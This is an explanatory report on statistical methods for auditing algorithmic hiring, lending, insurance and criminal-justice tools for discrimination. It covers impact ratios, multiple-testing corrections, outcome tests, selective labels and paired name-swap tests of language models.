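The Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC (1978) adopted with three other agencies, allow exceptions to the 0.8 threshold. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact, if the gap is significant in both statistical and practical terms or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not significant, or if a recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of candidates. When one employer's numbers are too small, the agencies may consider results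 from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. That could help an auditor of software that many employers share.

The ratio of pass rates can be misleading for a tool that passes nearly everyone. If 95 percent of white applicants and 80 percent of Black applicants pass, the ratio is 0.84, but the tool rejects Black applicants at four times the rate of white applicants. It makes sense to report rejection rates as well.

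Under the guidelines, agencies normally leave the individual steps of a selection process alone if the process as a whole has no adverse impact. Auditing just the screener still has legal value, because the Supreme Court held in Connecticut v. Teal (1982) that an employer can't defend a biased step by showing that later steps made up for it. In that case, Black candidates had passed a written test at 68 percent of the white rate, and the state had then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white ones. The Court held that the people who failed the test could still sue. The EEOC's plan to rescind parts of the guidelines doesn't change that ruling, and according to the National Law Review, the EEOC wrote in its summary that the plan would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

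### The pymetrics study

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applied the ratio and the z-test to 4.2 million real applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Between December 2018 and December 2022, the applicants had all played the online games that pymetrics uses to screen candidates. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not block publication.

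For each client's job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The study counted applicants who scored above 0.5 as recommended and the rest, on average 42 percent of applications, as rejected. The researchers could not see whom the employers hired, but a position drew 2,404 applications on average, so few recruiters could have read them all.

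Together, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, which passes easily. The results differed when the researchers tested each position separately.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
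| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| The group's applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The positions with adverse impact on Black applicants attracted many Black applicants, so a tenth of positions accounts for a quarter of applications. Only 17 positions showed adverse impact on women and one on men. When the researchers combined race and sex, however, 44 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of that increase may come from the method, because the highest rate among eight groups will usually be higher than the highest among four.

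These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. The 2021 outside audit supported that claim for the seven models it examined.

Even if every position were fair, chance would push about 19 of the 772 past 1.96 in the direction that disadvantages Black applicants. The number would be higher because the comparison is with whichever group did best. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It uses each test's p-value, which is the probability that a fair tool would produce a gap at least that large. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests, then reports the first k tests as findings, using the largest k whose p-value is at or below this limit.

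For example, five positions might have p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the auditor reports the first three. The fourth, at 0.045, would have counted as significant if it had been audited alone. The correction is meant to keep false alarms to about 5 percent of the findings, or roughly four of the 82 positions.

Without the correction, 136 positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this count may be equally relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC may choose to investigate particular employers with such positions. The correction is right for a claim about the vendor's models as a whole. An applicant suing over one job has to prove only one gap, so the correction isn't needed unless the lawyers found that job by searching through hundreds.

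About 60 percent of applicants had no race on record, and the data contained no names from which to estimate it. The researchers tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left more than half of the 1,746 positions untested for Black applicants. They expect their results to understate the total adverse impact. That is surely right for the number of people affected, but the 10.62 percent figure could be too high or too low, because employers that collected race data may differ from those that did not.

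Many of the applicants also lived outside the United States, and London was the most common city in the data. A gap among these applicants is evidence about the model, but it would not support a Title VII claim by a London applicant to a British employer. The data also do not show whether the games predict job performance, so an employer could still try to justify the gaps.

### How pooling and controls hide a gap

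Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains the difference between the pooled and separate results with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Averaged together, the two patterns cancel out. Pooling can hide a gap even if the tool disadvantages Black applicants in every job:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
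|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 480 of 800 (60%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 60 of 200 (30%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 1.04 |

The tool recommends Black applicants at a lower rate for each job but at a higher rate overall, because most of them applied for the warehouse job, where it recommends a larger share of applicants. The same effect can also suggest bias where there is none. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44 percent of men and 35 percent of women to graduate study, mainly because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

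The guidelines refer to the selection process "for a job", which supports testing each position separately. New York City's Local Law 144 may instead support pooling data. According to Bommasani and colleagues, its official example appears to merge a vendor's data from several employers. A vendor with results like those of pymetrics would pass if tested on merged data.

Separating the data too finely can also hide discrimination. The lender whose model marks down people with cheap phones approves 80 percent of applicants with expensive phones and 40 percent of those with cheap ones, whatever their race. If 700 of 1,000 Black applicants and 300 of 1,000 white applicants have cheap phones, the approval rates are 52 and 68 percent, a ratio of 0.76. An auditor who compares only people with the same kind of phone finds no racial gap.

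A regression that controls for phone type would be falsely reassuring in the same way. Coots and colleagues note that an audit that controls for every input to a race-blind model will correctly find that race has no effect of its own, however much harm the inputs do. But leaving out a legitimate factor such as income can exaggerate or conceal a gap. The auditor should control for a factor only if evidence shows that it predicts default, and should report the gap with and without each disputed control.

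### People rejected everywhere

At pymetrics, 42 models were used for positions at more than one employer, so some applicants could receive the identical score twice instead of the fresh assessment they could normally hope for from a second employer. Even when the models differed, they used the same game results, which the company kept and reused for 330 days.

Bommasani and colleagues found that 10 percent of people who applied for four positions were recommended for none. If each position had independently rejected 42 percent of its applicants, the figure would have been 0.42⁴, or about 3 percent. The study calculated its own baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rates exceeded that baseline for every number of applications. Only 522 people applied for ten positions, and 4 percent of them, about 21 people, were recommended for none.

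The researchers then had pymetrics run 939 randomly sampled applicants through 495 models. Each applicant would have passed at least 52 of them. But when the simulation limited people to models for jobs that similar applicants had sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

The study attributes this to reliance on a single vendor, and compares its data with an experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. In that experiment, rejections followed the pattern expected if the companies decided independently. The comparison is less persuasive than it looks because Kline's team designed the résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and even recruiters who never share information will tend to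 reject the same weak candidates. Because the pymetrics data include no outside measure of ability, the vendor's influence can't be separated from real differences between applicants. The reuse of game results is still a concern, since someone who played badly on one day would carry the result into every application for most of a year.

Discrimination law offers these people little unless they can tie the rejections to a protected trait.

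### The outcome test in lending

Unlike employers, lenders often know how the people they accepted turned out. The economist Gary Becker proposed using such outcomes to test for discrimination. If a lender demands more of Black applicants than of white ones, the Black borrowers it accepts should be safer, so their loans should perform better. Unusually good results for one group suggest that the lender held that group to a higher standard.

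Comparing default rates is a poor way to apply this test. Consider a lender that approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10 percent. In group A, half the approved borrowers have a risk of 2 percent and half have a risk of 8 percent, so 5 percent default. In group B, a fifth have a risk of 2 percent and the rest 8 percent, so 6.8 percent default. By this comparison, the lender would appear to have favored group B, though it applied the same cutoff to everyone.

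The test can miss real discrimination for the same reason. Suppose the lender rejects anyone in a third group, C, whose risk is above 6 percent, and everyone it approves in that group has a risk of 5 percent. Groups A and C then default at the same rate, so the test finds nothing. Becker's argument is about marginal borrowers, who only just got a loan, but a default rate averages them with borrowers who qualified easily. Economists call this problem inframarginality.

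Comparing profits reduces the problem when the lender sets a separate interest rate for each borrower. A lender that prices risk accurately and competes for customers should expect the same return on every loan, so average returns should match even if one group is riskier. If a lender makes ten one-year loans of $1,000 to one group at 20 percent and one borrower pays nothing back, it collects $10,800, a return of 8 percent. If it makes ten of the same loans to another group at 30 percent and two borrowers pay nothing back, it collects $10,400, a return of 4 percent. The second group pays a higher rate but is charged less relative to its risk.

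### Profit by group at an online lender

Coots and colleagues ran this test on 79,251 three-year personal loans that an online platform made in 2019. They had the monthly repayments and every input to the platform's model, and they estimated race with BISG and sex from first names. For each group they added up the cash flows and found the internal rate of return, the annual rate r that satisfies:

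L = Σₜ Cₜ ÷ (1 + r)^(t/12)

L is the total amount lent to the group, and Cₜ is the amount its members repaid in month t. Dividing by a power of 1 + r gives late payments less weight than early ones.

Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3 percent and loans to women 9.1 percent. Women therefore paid too much relative to their risk, and Black borrowers paid too little.

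The researchers checked other explanations. A cautious lender might accept lower returns from safer customers, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, and the platform's own targets called for higher returns from them. Another possibility was that these groups shopped around more and took only the best offers, but the gaps remained when the team used 125,345 later applications to estimate returns as if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested.

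The remaining explanation was errors in estimating risk, which the researchers had seen only in their own version of the platform's model. To check the platform itself, they compared borrowers who paid the same interest rate. Among them, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. Outside auditors could repeat this check because it needs only interest rates, repayment records and estimates of race and sex.

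Adding race and sex to the researchers' model corrected the mispricing that the audit found. It would also have cut approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points, raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points, and increased approvals of women by 1.5 points. Although this is the most direct correction, a lender that made it would be committing disparate treatment, which is illegal.

The evidence on women's prices is fairly strong, since the returns, the model and the default rates are all consistent. But three-year loans from 2019 ran through the pandemic, and part of the gaps may reflect job losses and relief payments that no lender could have predicted. The test also doesn't detect discrimination in approvals. A lender could turn away half its qualified Black applicants at random, price the remaining loans correctly, and still earn equal profits across groups.

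Equal profit is also a narrow test of fairness. If Black borrowers default more often because their families have less wealth to fall back on, a lender that charges them more to cover the extra defaults still passes.

### Regression on prices with no randomness

Auditors also test prices with a regression, which estimates how much more one group pays after accounting for legitimate risk factors. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, argue that the standard version calculates its uncertainty incorrectly when an algorithm sets the price. The model is:

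price = a + b × group + c × risk + r

The coefficient b is the gap between groups, and r is whatever the formula doesn't explain. The textbook standard error for b assumes r is random noise of constant size. But an algorithm that always gives the same profile the same price produces no noise. Here, r exists because the real pricing rule has bends and steps that a straight line cannot fit, and these may be larger in some neighborhoods than in others.

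The estimate of b is still a usable average gap, but its margin of error needs correcting, since it now depends only on which profiles the auditor happened to sample. Huang and Hooker recommend robust standard errors, a method developed between the 1960s and 1980s that uses the actual pattern of the residuals. The simple z-test for selection rates doesn't need this correction because its uncertainty already comes from which people happened to apply.

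The correction to the standard errors was tested on ProPublica's data on car insurance in Illinois, which cover 34 insurers and 923 zip codes. All the quotes were for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record. The corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the textbook ones, so no simple safety margin would have fixed the problem. In zip codes where most residents were not white, the driver was quoted $34 to $158 a year more than in white zip codes with similar insurance losses.

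The correction changed no results for that gap, because all 34 insurers failed with or without it. It mattered far more in a test for proxies, in which the auditor runs the regression with and without the group variable and measures how much the coefficient on a suspected proxy shifts. A large shift means the proxy's coefficient had been capturing some of the effect of race. Standard practice treats the two estimates as independent even though both come from the same prices, which greatly overstates the uncertainty of the shift. At one insurer, Farmers Automobile, the coefficient on local risk shifted by 22 percent. The z-score of that shift was 1.1 under the usual formula and 12.6 under the corrected one. The correction raised the number of insurers with a significant shift from zero to all 34, and at 16 of them the shift also exceeded 10 percent.

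A significant shift is weak evidence of wrongdoing by itself. The suspected proxy was the state's figure for insurance losses in each zip code, and higher losses are a plausible reason to charge more. The loss figures were from 2012 to 2014, while the quotes were from 2017, and the auditors could not see the insurers' own risk data. The statistical correction also applies to loan prices, but the Illinois results are about neighborhoods and car insurance.

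Huang and Hooker also want to use equivalence testing, under which a lender passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within a tolerance fixed in advance. In an ordinary test, a lender can pass because the sample was too small to reveal a gap. Under equivalence testing, a wide interval that crosses the limit counts as "insufficient information". This is a better rule for regulators, but the result depends heavily on the tolerance. The insurer with the smallest gap charged 9 percent more in minority zip codes, which was inside the limit of 0.8 for the price ratio. It failed only because the $34 difference exceeded a separate limit of $18.51.

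### Rearrest as a measure of crime

Auditors of sentencing and bail tools usually compare scores with later arrests. Take two neighborhoods with 1,000 released defendants each, and suppose 300 people in each commit a new crime. Police catch half of them in the heavily patrolled neighborhood and a quarter in the other, so the rearrest rates are 15 percent and 7.5 percent. A tool trained on these records will rate people from the heavily patrolled neighborhood as twice as risky. It can do this without using addresses, because heavy patrols also give people longer arrest records, and nearly every tool counts past arrests.

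The tool will pass an audit that relies on the same records, because its predictions of 15 and 7.5 percent match the rearrest rates exactly. It looks perfectly calibrated even though people in the two neighborhoods behaved identically. Error rates are unreliable too, because 225 of the 925 people counted as not having reoffended in the lightly patrolled neighborhood did commit a crime. More data from the same police force would make the tool and the audit more precise, but no more accurate about crime.

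The score can also influence the outcome. If a high score leads a judge to order frequent check-ins and drug tests, officials will find violations they would have missed in someone with a low score.

An auditor can calculate how much uneven policing would overturn a finding. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the rearrest rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white ones. If Black reoffenders were about 1.3 times as likely to be caught as white reoffenders, the underlying rates would be equal. A difference that large is easy to believe for drug offenses. The American Civil Liberties Union (2020), in *A Tale of Two Countries*, found that police arrested Black Americans for marijuana possession at 3.6 times the white rate, although the two groups used the drug at similar rates. Such a difference is less plausible for robbery, which victims often report. Repeating the audit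 with only such offenses is a useful check, but they are rarer, so the results will be less certain.

### Defendants the court never released

A court that detains someone before trial never finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Validation studies therefore use released defendants, whom judges have chosen partly on information that the tool lacks, such as how a person behaved in court. The effect can look like racial bias in the tool. In this example, the score is equally accurate for both groups:

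| Defendants with the same high score | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Would be rearrested if released | 50 | 50 |
| Released by the judge | 80 | 40 |
| Released and rearrested | 40 | 12 |
| Rearrest rate among those released | 50% | 30% |

The judge released most of the white defendants but only the Black defendants who seemed safest. An auditor who sees only the last two rows would conclude that the tool exaggerates Black defendants' risk. With different numbers, the same selection could hide real exaggeration.

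Without further assumptions, the data give only a range for each group's true rearrest rate. For Black defendants, the rate is 12 percent if none of the 60 detained would have been rearrested and 72 percent if all of them would have been. For white defendants, the range is 40 to 60 percent. These ranges overlap, so the data cannot show whether the tool is biased.

In courts that assign cases at random, differences between judges can narrow the range. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, of whom 14 are rearrested, and a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants, of whom 27 are rearrested. If the lenient judge released everyone the strict one would have, the extra 20 people account for 13 rearrests, a rate of 65 percent. These 20 people are the marginal cases that Becker's test requires, so an auditor can compare their rearrest rates by race. The auditor still has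 to use the trend to estimate outcomes for the last ten defendants, whom neither judge would release.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) used random assignment in this way to estimate how New York City defendants would have behaved if released. It found that a machine learning model trained without data on race still discriminated against Black defendants. The method depends on judges broadly agreeing about who is riskiest. If the lenient judge is lenient only toward certain kinds of defendant, the extra people released reveal little about those still in jail.

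## Paired tests that change only the applicant's identity

Groups of real applicants differ in experience, income and criminal record, so a gap between their outcomes in a decision log could reflect those differences rather than bias. A paired test removes those differences. The auditor submits two applications that are identical except for signs of a protected trait, such as the name, and compares the decisions. A consistent gap across pairs is direct evidence of disparate treatment, and the auditor needs only black-box access to find one.

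The best-known example is the 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that white-sounding names brought more callbacks. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later found a smaller gap in the same direction at large companies. A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would notice, but a language model can process each version without access to the other.

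### Building the pairs

The auditor starts with real job postings, loan applications or court files. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) generated four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 entry-level American job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

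The paired applications must be identical except for the identity cues, and testers need to check that they are. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic comparison that rejected any difference outside the cues they had inserted. The risk of unintended differences is greater when a language model writes the résumés, since it may make one version sound more capable. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, write neutral résumés first and add a single cue in a separate step. They also include unqualified candidates, because a cue can wrongly promote someone as well as wrongly demote them.

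The auditor also needs to test the cue itself, by showing the names to people or models and asking what race, sex and social class they suggest. When Keita and colleagues did this with four models, the models recognized the Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab versions at least 98.5 percent of the time, but the white versions only 8 percent of the time. For the white versions, they mostly answered that they could not tell. A gap between the white and Black versions in that study may therefore arise partly because the Black applicant's background is visible and the white applicant's usually isn't. Using many names also helps, because a result from two or three may depend on a quirk of one of them. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each combination of race and gender.

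The prompt has to stay the same for every candidate. Gao and colleagues told each model that it was a hiring manager and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to offer a phone screen. Each prompt contained one candidate, which avoids the order effects that appear when a model chooses between two. An auditor investigating a particular employer should test the actual product it uses if possible, since the product's instructions and cutoff could create or remove a gap between groups.

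### Measuring the noise

Language models can give different answers to the same question, even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Trivial changes in wording also affect their answers. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, made 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and about 5 percent of the decisions changed. So if a tool changes 4 percent of its decisions when the name changes, the name may not be the cause.

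To measure noise in a tool's decisions, auditors submit some applications twice without changes and make meaningless edits to others. They can also swap one white name for another. These checks matter most for a flip rate, the share of pairs with different decisions, because noise raises it. Noise matters less for the gap between two groups, since random changes should help each group about equally often.

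When a test compares more than two groups, the range of their scores should be compared with the range from the same number of runs of one unchanged profile. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gave each profile six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders, and measured the difference between the highest and lowest scores. An early draft compared this range with the difference between two runs of the same profile, found that it was 2.4 times as large, and reported this as substantial bias. But six scores normally have a wider range than two, even without bias. With fair dice, the difference between the highest and lowest averages 4.1 for six dice and 1.9 for two. For scores that follow a bell curve, the ratio is 2.25, so almost all of the apparent bias came from the method.

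### McNemar's test on GPT-3.5

For yes-or-no decisions, the standard test is McNemar's. It ignores every pair in which both candidates got the same answer, because those pairs contain no information about which group the tool favors. If the tool favors neither group, each remaining pair is like a coin toss. The formula is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the white candidate got a yes, and c is the number in which only the Black candidate did. Chance alone would put the result above 3.84 about 5 percent of the time.

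Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. The two candidates got the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In the other 1,396, only the white candidate got a yes 953 times and only the Black candidate 443 times, a difference of 510. With a continuity correction, χ² is (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396, or about 186, which is far larger than chance would plausibly produce. Dividing 510 by all 24,024 pairs gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points.

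The test assumes the pairs are independent, but each posting supplied four. The researchers therefore also redrew the postings at random 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. This gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points, so the clustering made little difference.

Gao and colleagues say the gap is larger than the one in the Kline experiment, which they put at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. Keita and colleagues put the Kline gap at 2.1 points, so a safer conclusion is that GPT-3.5 treated the names about as unequally as large American employers did.

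Scores and salaries require a different test, such as a paired t-test on the difference within each pair. For a ranking tool, Yashwant and colleagues count how many places a candidate moves and check whether they drop off the shortlist. In their trial with 100 candidates, scores and shortlists stayed within tolerance but the rank changes produced a borderline warning, so an audit of scores alone could have missed the problem.

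### Newer models often favor the other group

Gao and colleagues tested 13 other models, all released in 2024 or later, and none favored white names. Seven favored Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Two more did so by about 0.4 points, but those results were not statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four showed no clear gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with gender results favored women, by up to 5.8 points.

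The researchers attribute the reversal to changes in how companies train models to behave after the initial training on text. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, so the evidence that older models generally favored white men is thin. The evidence about later models is much stronger because it covers eight developers. Title VII also protects white and male applicants, so they could bring a disparate treatment claim against an employer that uses one of these models.

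Two other audits found differences in the same direction. Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from four models. Wherever a consistent pattern in hiring scores remained after their corrections, white men's names scored lowest, although the effect was less than a third of the typical variation between runs.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* reports on nine models that had to choose between two equally qualified candidates. They generally chose white men least often, though GPT-5 was close to even. When the models could decline to choose, GPT-5 correctly did so in 98 percent of equal pairs for software engineering jobs, compared with 18 percent for the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

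The same study checked whether the models could pick the better candidate, which most bias audits leave out. When one candidate had a single extra qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose that candidate in about 90 percent of pairs and GPT-4o-mini in about 55 percent. Most of the errors were refusals to choose, and mistakes favored each demographic group at similar rates. In these tests, identity mattered mainly when candidates were equally qualified. A test that uses only equally qualified candidates may therefore exaggerate the effect of identity in a real applicant pool, though closely matched candidates are probably common when hundreds of people apply for one job.

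### Higher salaries for men

Keita and colleagues found that models' salary estimates favored men. They turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions, for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. Each model did this once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

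The versions differed in more than the name. One résumé belonged in one version to Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and in another to Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" professional and "technical lead". A person who preferred the second might simply have wanted a technical lead. To separate the effect of the applicant's gender from that of the descriptions, the researchers swapped the descriptions in 300 of the résumés, so that some combined a man's name, title and pronouns with the descriptions written for women, and others did the reverse. They ran this test on four of the models.

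| Model, as ordinary recruiter | Effect of a man's name, title and pronouns | Effect of male-coded descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% |

In the senior role, the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect only for Llama. The main result therefore reflects both how people describe men and women and who the applicant appears to be. A language model wrote the descriptions, and no human raters had checked them.

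### Summaries that change with the name

Some employers use a language model to summarize résumés but leave the decision to a person. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly a million such summaries with four models, changing only the applicant's name. The first three sentences of each summary had to report facts from the résumé, and the fourth explain how well the applicant suited the job. The facts hardly changed with the name. The fourth sentence usually changed little too, but in a minority of cases it changed a lot, particularly with the three open models. One summary for a chief executive's job described the applicant as having "the ability to direct staff", while the version with another name listed "staff management" as experience.

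The researchers then had two models score each applicant from 1 to 10. When the models read the full résumé, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, these consistent differences almost disappeared, but the same applicant's score varied more from name to name. To measure this variation, the researchers gave each applicant eight names and calculated the share of the 28 possible pairs of names that led to different decisions, which is k(8 − k) ÷ 28 if k of the names pass. With a passing score of 6, the average share rose from 5.6 percent with the full résumé to 8.8 percent with only the fourth sentence for one model, and from 2.9 to 10.2 percent for the other.

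McNemar's test can't detect this kind of instability. If 1,000 pairs favor white names and 1,000 favor Black names, b equals c and the test finds no difference between the groups, although 2,000 pairs got different decisions. But the name may not be the main cause of the instability. When changing the name shifted the fourth sentence sharply, rerunning the same name also shifted it sharply in 72 to 88 percent of cases, so the model handled most of these résumés inconsistently anyway. An employer could find many of them by running each résumé twice, then have a person review the unstable ones.

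### Why the hiring audits disagree

| Audit | What changed | What the model produced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Yes or no to a phone screen | GPT-3.5 favored white and male names; later models mostly did the reverse or showed no gap |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns, affiliations, descriptions | Salary estimate | Higher for men in all ten combinations |
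| Nghiem and colleagues | Name | Written summary | Stable facts, less stable judgments |
| *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* | Name, or awards and memberships | Choice between equal candidates | White men generally chosen least |

The difference in cues explains part of the conflict. Gao and colleagues changed only the applicant's name, using names that also signal gender for the gender test. Keita and colleagues added gendered descriptions, which raised men's salaries in every model they tested. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the four models a man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary even without the descriptions.

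The direction of the gender gap may also depend on the type of output requested. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.1 returned a yes for women 2.12 percentage points more often than for men, while the DeepSeek model that Keita and colleagues used gave men salaries about 2 percent higher. A model asked to estimate a salary may be predicting what employers pay, which is less for women on average, whereas a model asked whether to interview someone has no such figure to reproduce. If this explanation is right, training a model to treat men and women equally in yes-or-no decisions could still leave the salary gap in place.

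Small changes to the prompt can also double a gap. When Keita and colleagues told the models to base the salary on the name only, while still supplying the entire résumé, Mistral's gap grew from 2.1 to 4.3 percent. The instruction may have invited the model to treat the name as important, so the smaller figure is the better guide to ordinary use. The role with fairness training narrowed the gap for some models and widened it for others. (Sam Marks and Adam Karvonen have found that realistic details about the employer can also bring out a gap that a bare prompt hides.)

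Results also differ between models, even within one family. Llama 3.1 8B favored Black names by 3.01 points, but the larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, showed no clear gap. An auditor should therefore record the exact model version and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes it.

### Paired tests on loan files

The largest recent test on real loan files changed the applicant's neighborhood and left out names. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, took mortgage applications that American lenders had rejected in 2023, all from neighborhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each by replacing the neighborhood's figures with those of a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar average income. This produced 8,373 pairs with the same applicant income, debts and loan. They then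 asked four small open models to approve or deny each application.

Three of the four models denied the minority-neighborhood version more often. The average gap was 12.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 8.8 for a version of Llama adapted to finance, and 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7 percent of the original applications and 34.0 percent of the same applications when the neighborhood was changed to a white one.

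Mistral 7B had an average gap of only 0.6 points, but its reasons for denial differed between neighborhoods. Among New York applications that it denied in both versions, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3 percent of the Hispanic-neighborhood versions and 7.7 percent of the white-neighborhood versions. An applicant can't correct or dispute a reason like that. The finance model cited credit history more often for minority neighborhoods in seven of the 15 combinations of state and group, although the prompt contained no credit history.

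Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighborhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. The first instruction slightly increased Qwen's gap. The researchers didn't use the prompt format these models were trained on, which may have weakened the instructions.

These gaps are probably larger than they would be at a bank. The prompt included the minority share of the neighborhood's population, which a lender has no good reason to give an underwriting model. It left out the credit score, so the models may have relied more on the neighborhood. The two neighborhoods in a pair could also differ slightly in income, which might explain some of the gap.

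Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, got the opposite result with names. The two Bank of England researchers wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that included a credit score and differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, approved both groups at the same rate. They repeated their core findings on Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the largest gap in the neighborhood study, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. It is more likely that the results differ because the studies used different cues, names instead of neighborhoods, and included different information in the applications.

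Other tests fit this pattern. Agarwal and colleagues report that earlier researchers found racial gaps in GPT-4 Turbo's mortgage decisions when prompts stated the applicant's race. Basu and Chakraborty, who mostly used names, ran about 110 pairs of loan cases across 11 models in February 2026 and found that no decision changed. An auditor who tests only names could therefore clear a model that reacts strongly to neighborhood. The best approach is to find out which fields the lender sends to the model and test each one that carries information about race.

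### Paired tests on sentencing and risk judgments

Changing a defendant's name can't affect their Public Safety Assessment, because neither name nor race is among its nine factors. Paired tests become useful when a language model reads a case file and recommends a sentence or judges risk.

Basu and Chakraborty tested this with short invented cases. In one, they named a first-time offender with two grams of marijuana either James Smith or Jamal Washington and asked the model to recommend a diversion program, probation or prison. Across 11 models, 3.7 percent of such decisions changed with the defendant's identity, which is within the 5 percent noise level. They also built 200 pairs from the charges, ages and prior records in ProPublica's COMPAS data, and 7.5 percent of GPT-5.2's decisions on these pairs changed.

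The second result, a flip rate of 7.5 percent, looks worse but doesn't establish racial bias. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.6 to 12.0 percent, which includes the noise level. The flip rate also doesn't show which group the changes went against. Only 15 pairs flipped, and at least 12 of them would have to go against the same group for the result to be significant by McNemar's test. In a further 50 pairs, changing the source of the risk assessment altered 14 percent of the decisions. That sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that auditors should also vary who supplied a risk score.

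Much larger tests exist for Chinese law. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, took 1,100 real criminal judgments and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's ethnicity, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial. This gave 177,100 versions. Legal experts excluded cases in which the fact was legally relevant, for example the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Sixteen models then predicted the prison term in months. The analysis can be written as:

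ln(months + 1) = case + b × changed fact + error

The "case" term gives each judgment its own starting point, so the regression compares a case only with altered versions of itself. A b of 0.05 would mean a sentence about 5 percent longer, such as 63 months instead of 60.

Hu and colleagues report bias in every model, most of it linked to demographic facts. Newer and larger models were not significantly fairer, unlike those in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. Models that came closer to the judges' real sentences tended to be more biased, and may have learned the judges' habits, including the unfair ones. The results may not hold in American courts, where the sentencing rules and the groups at risk are different.

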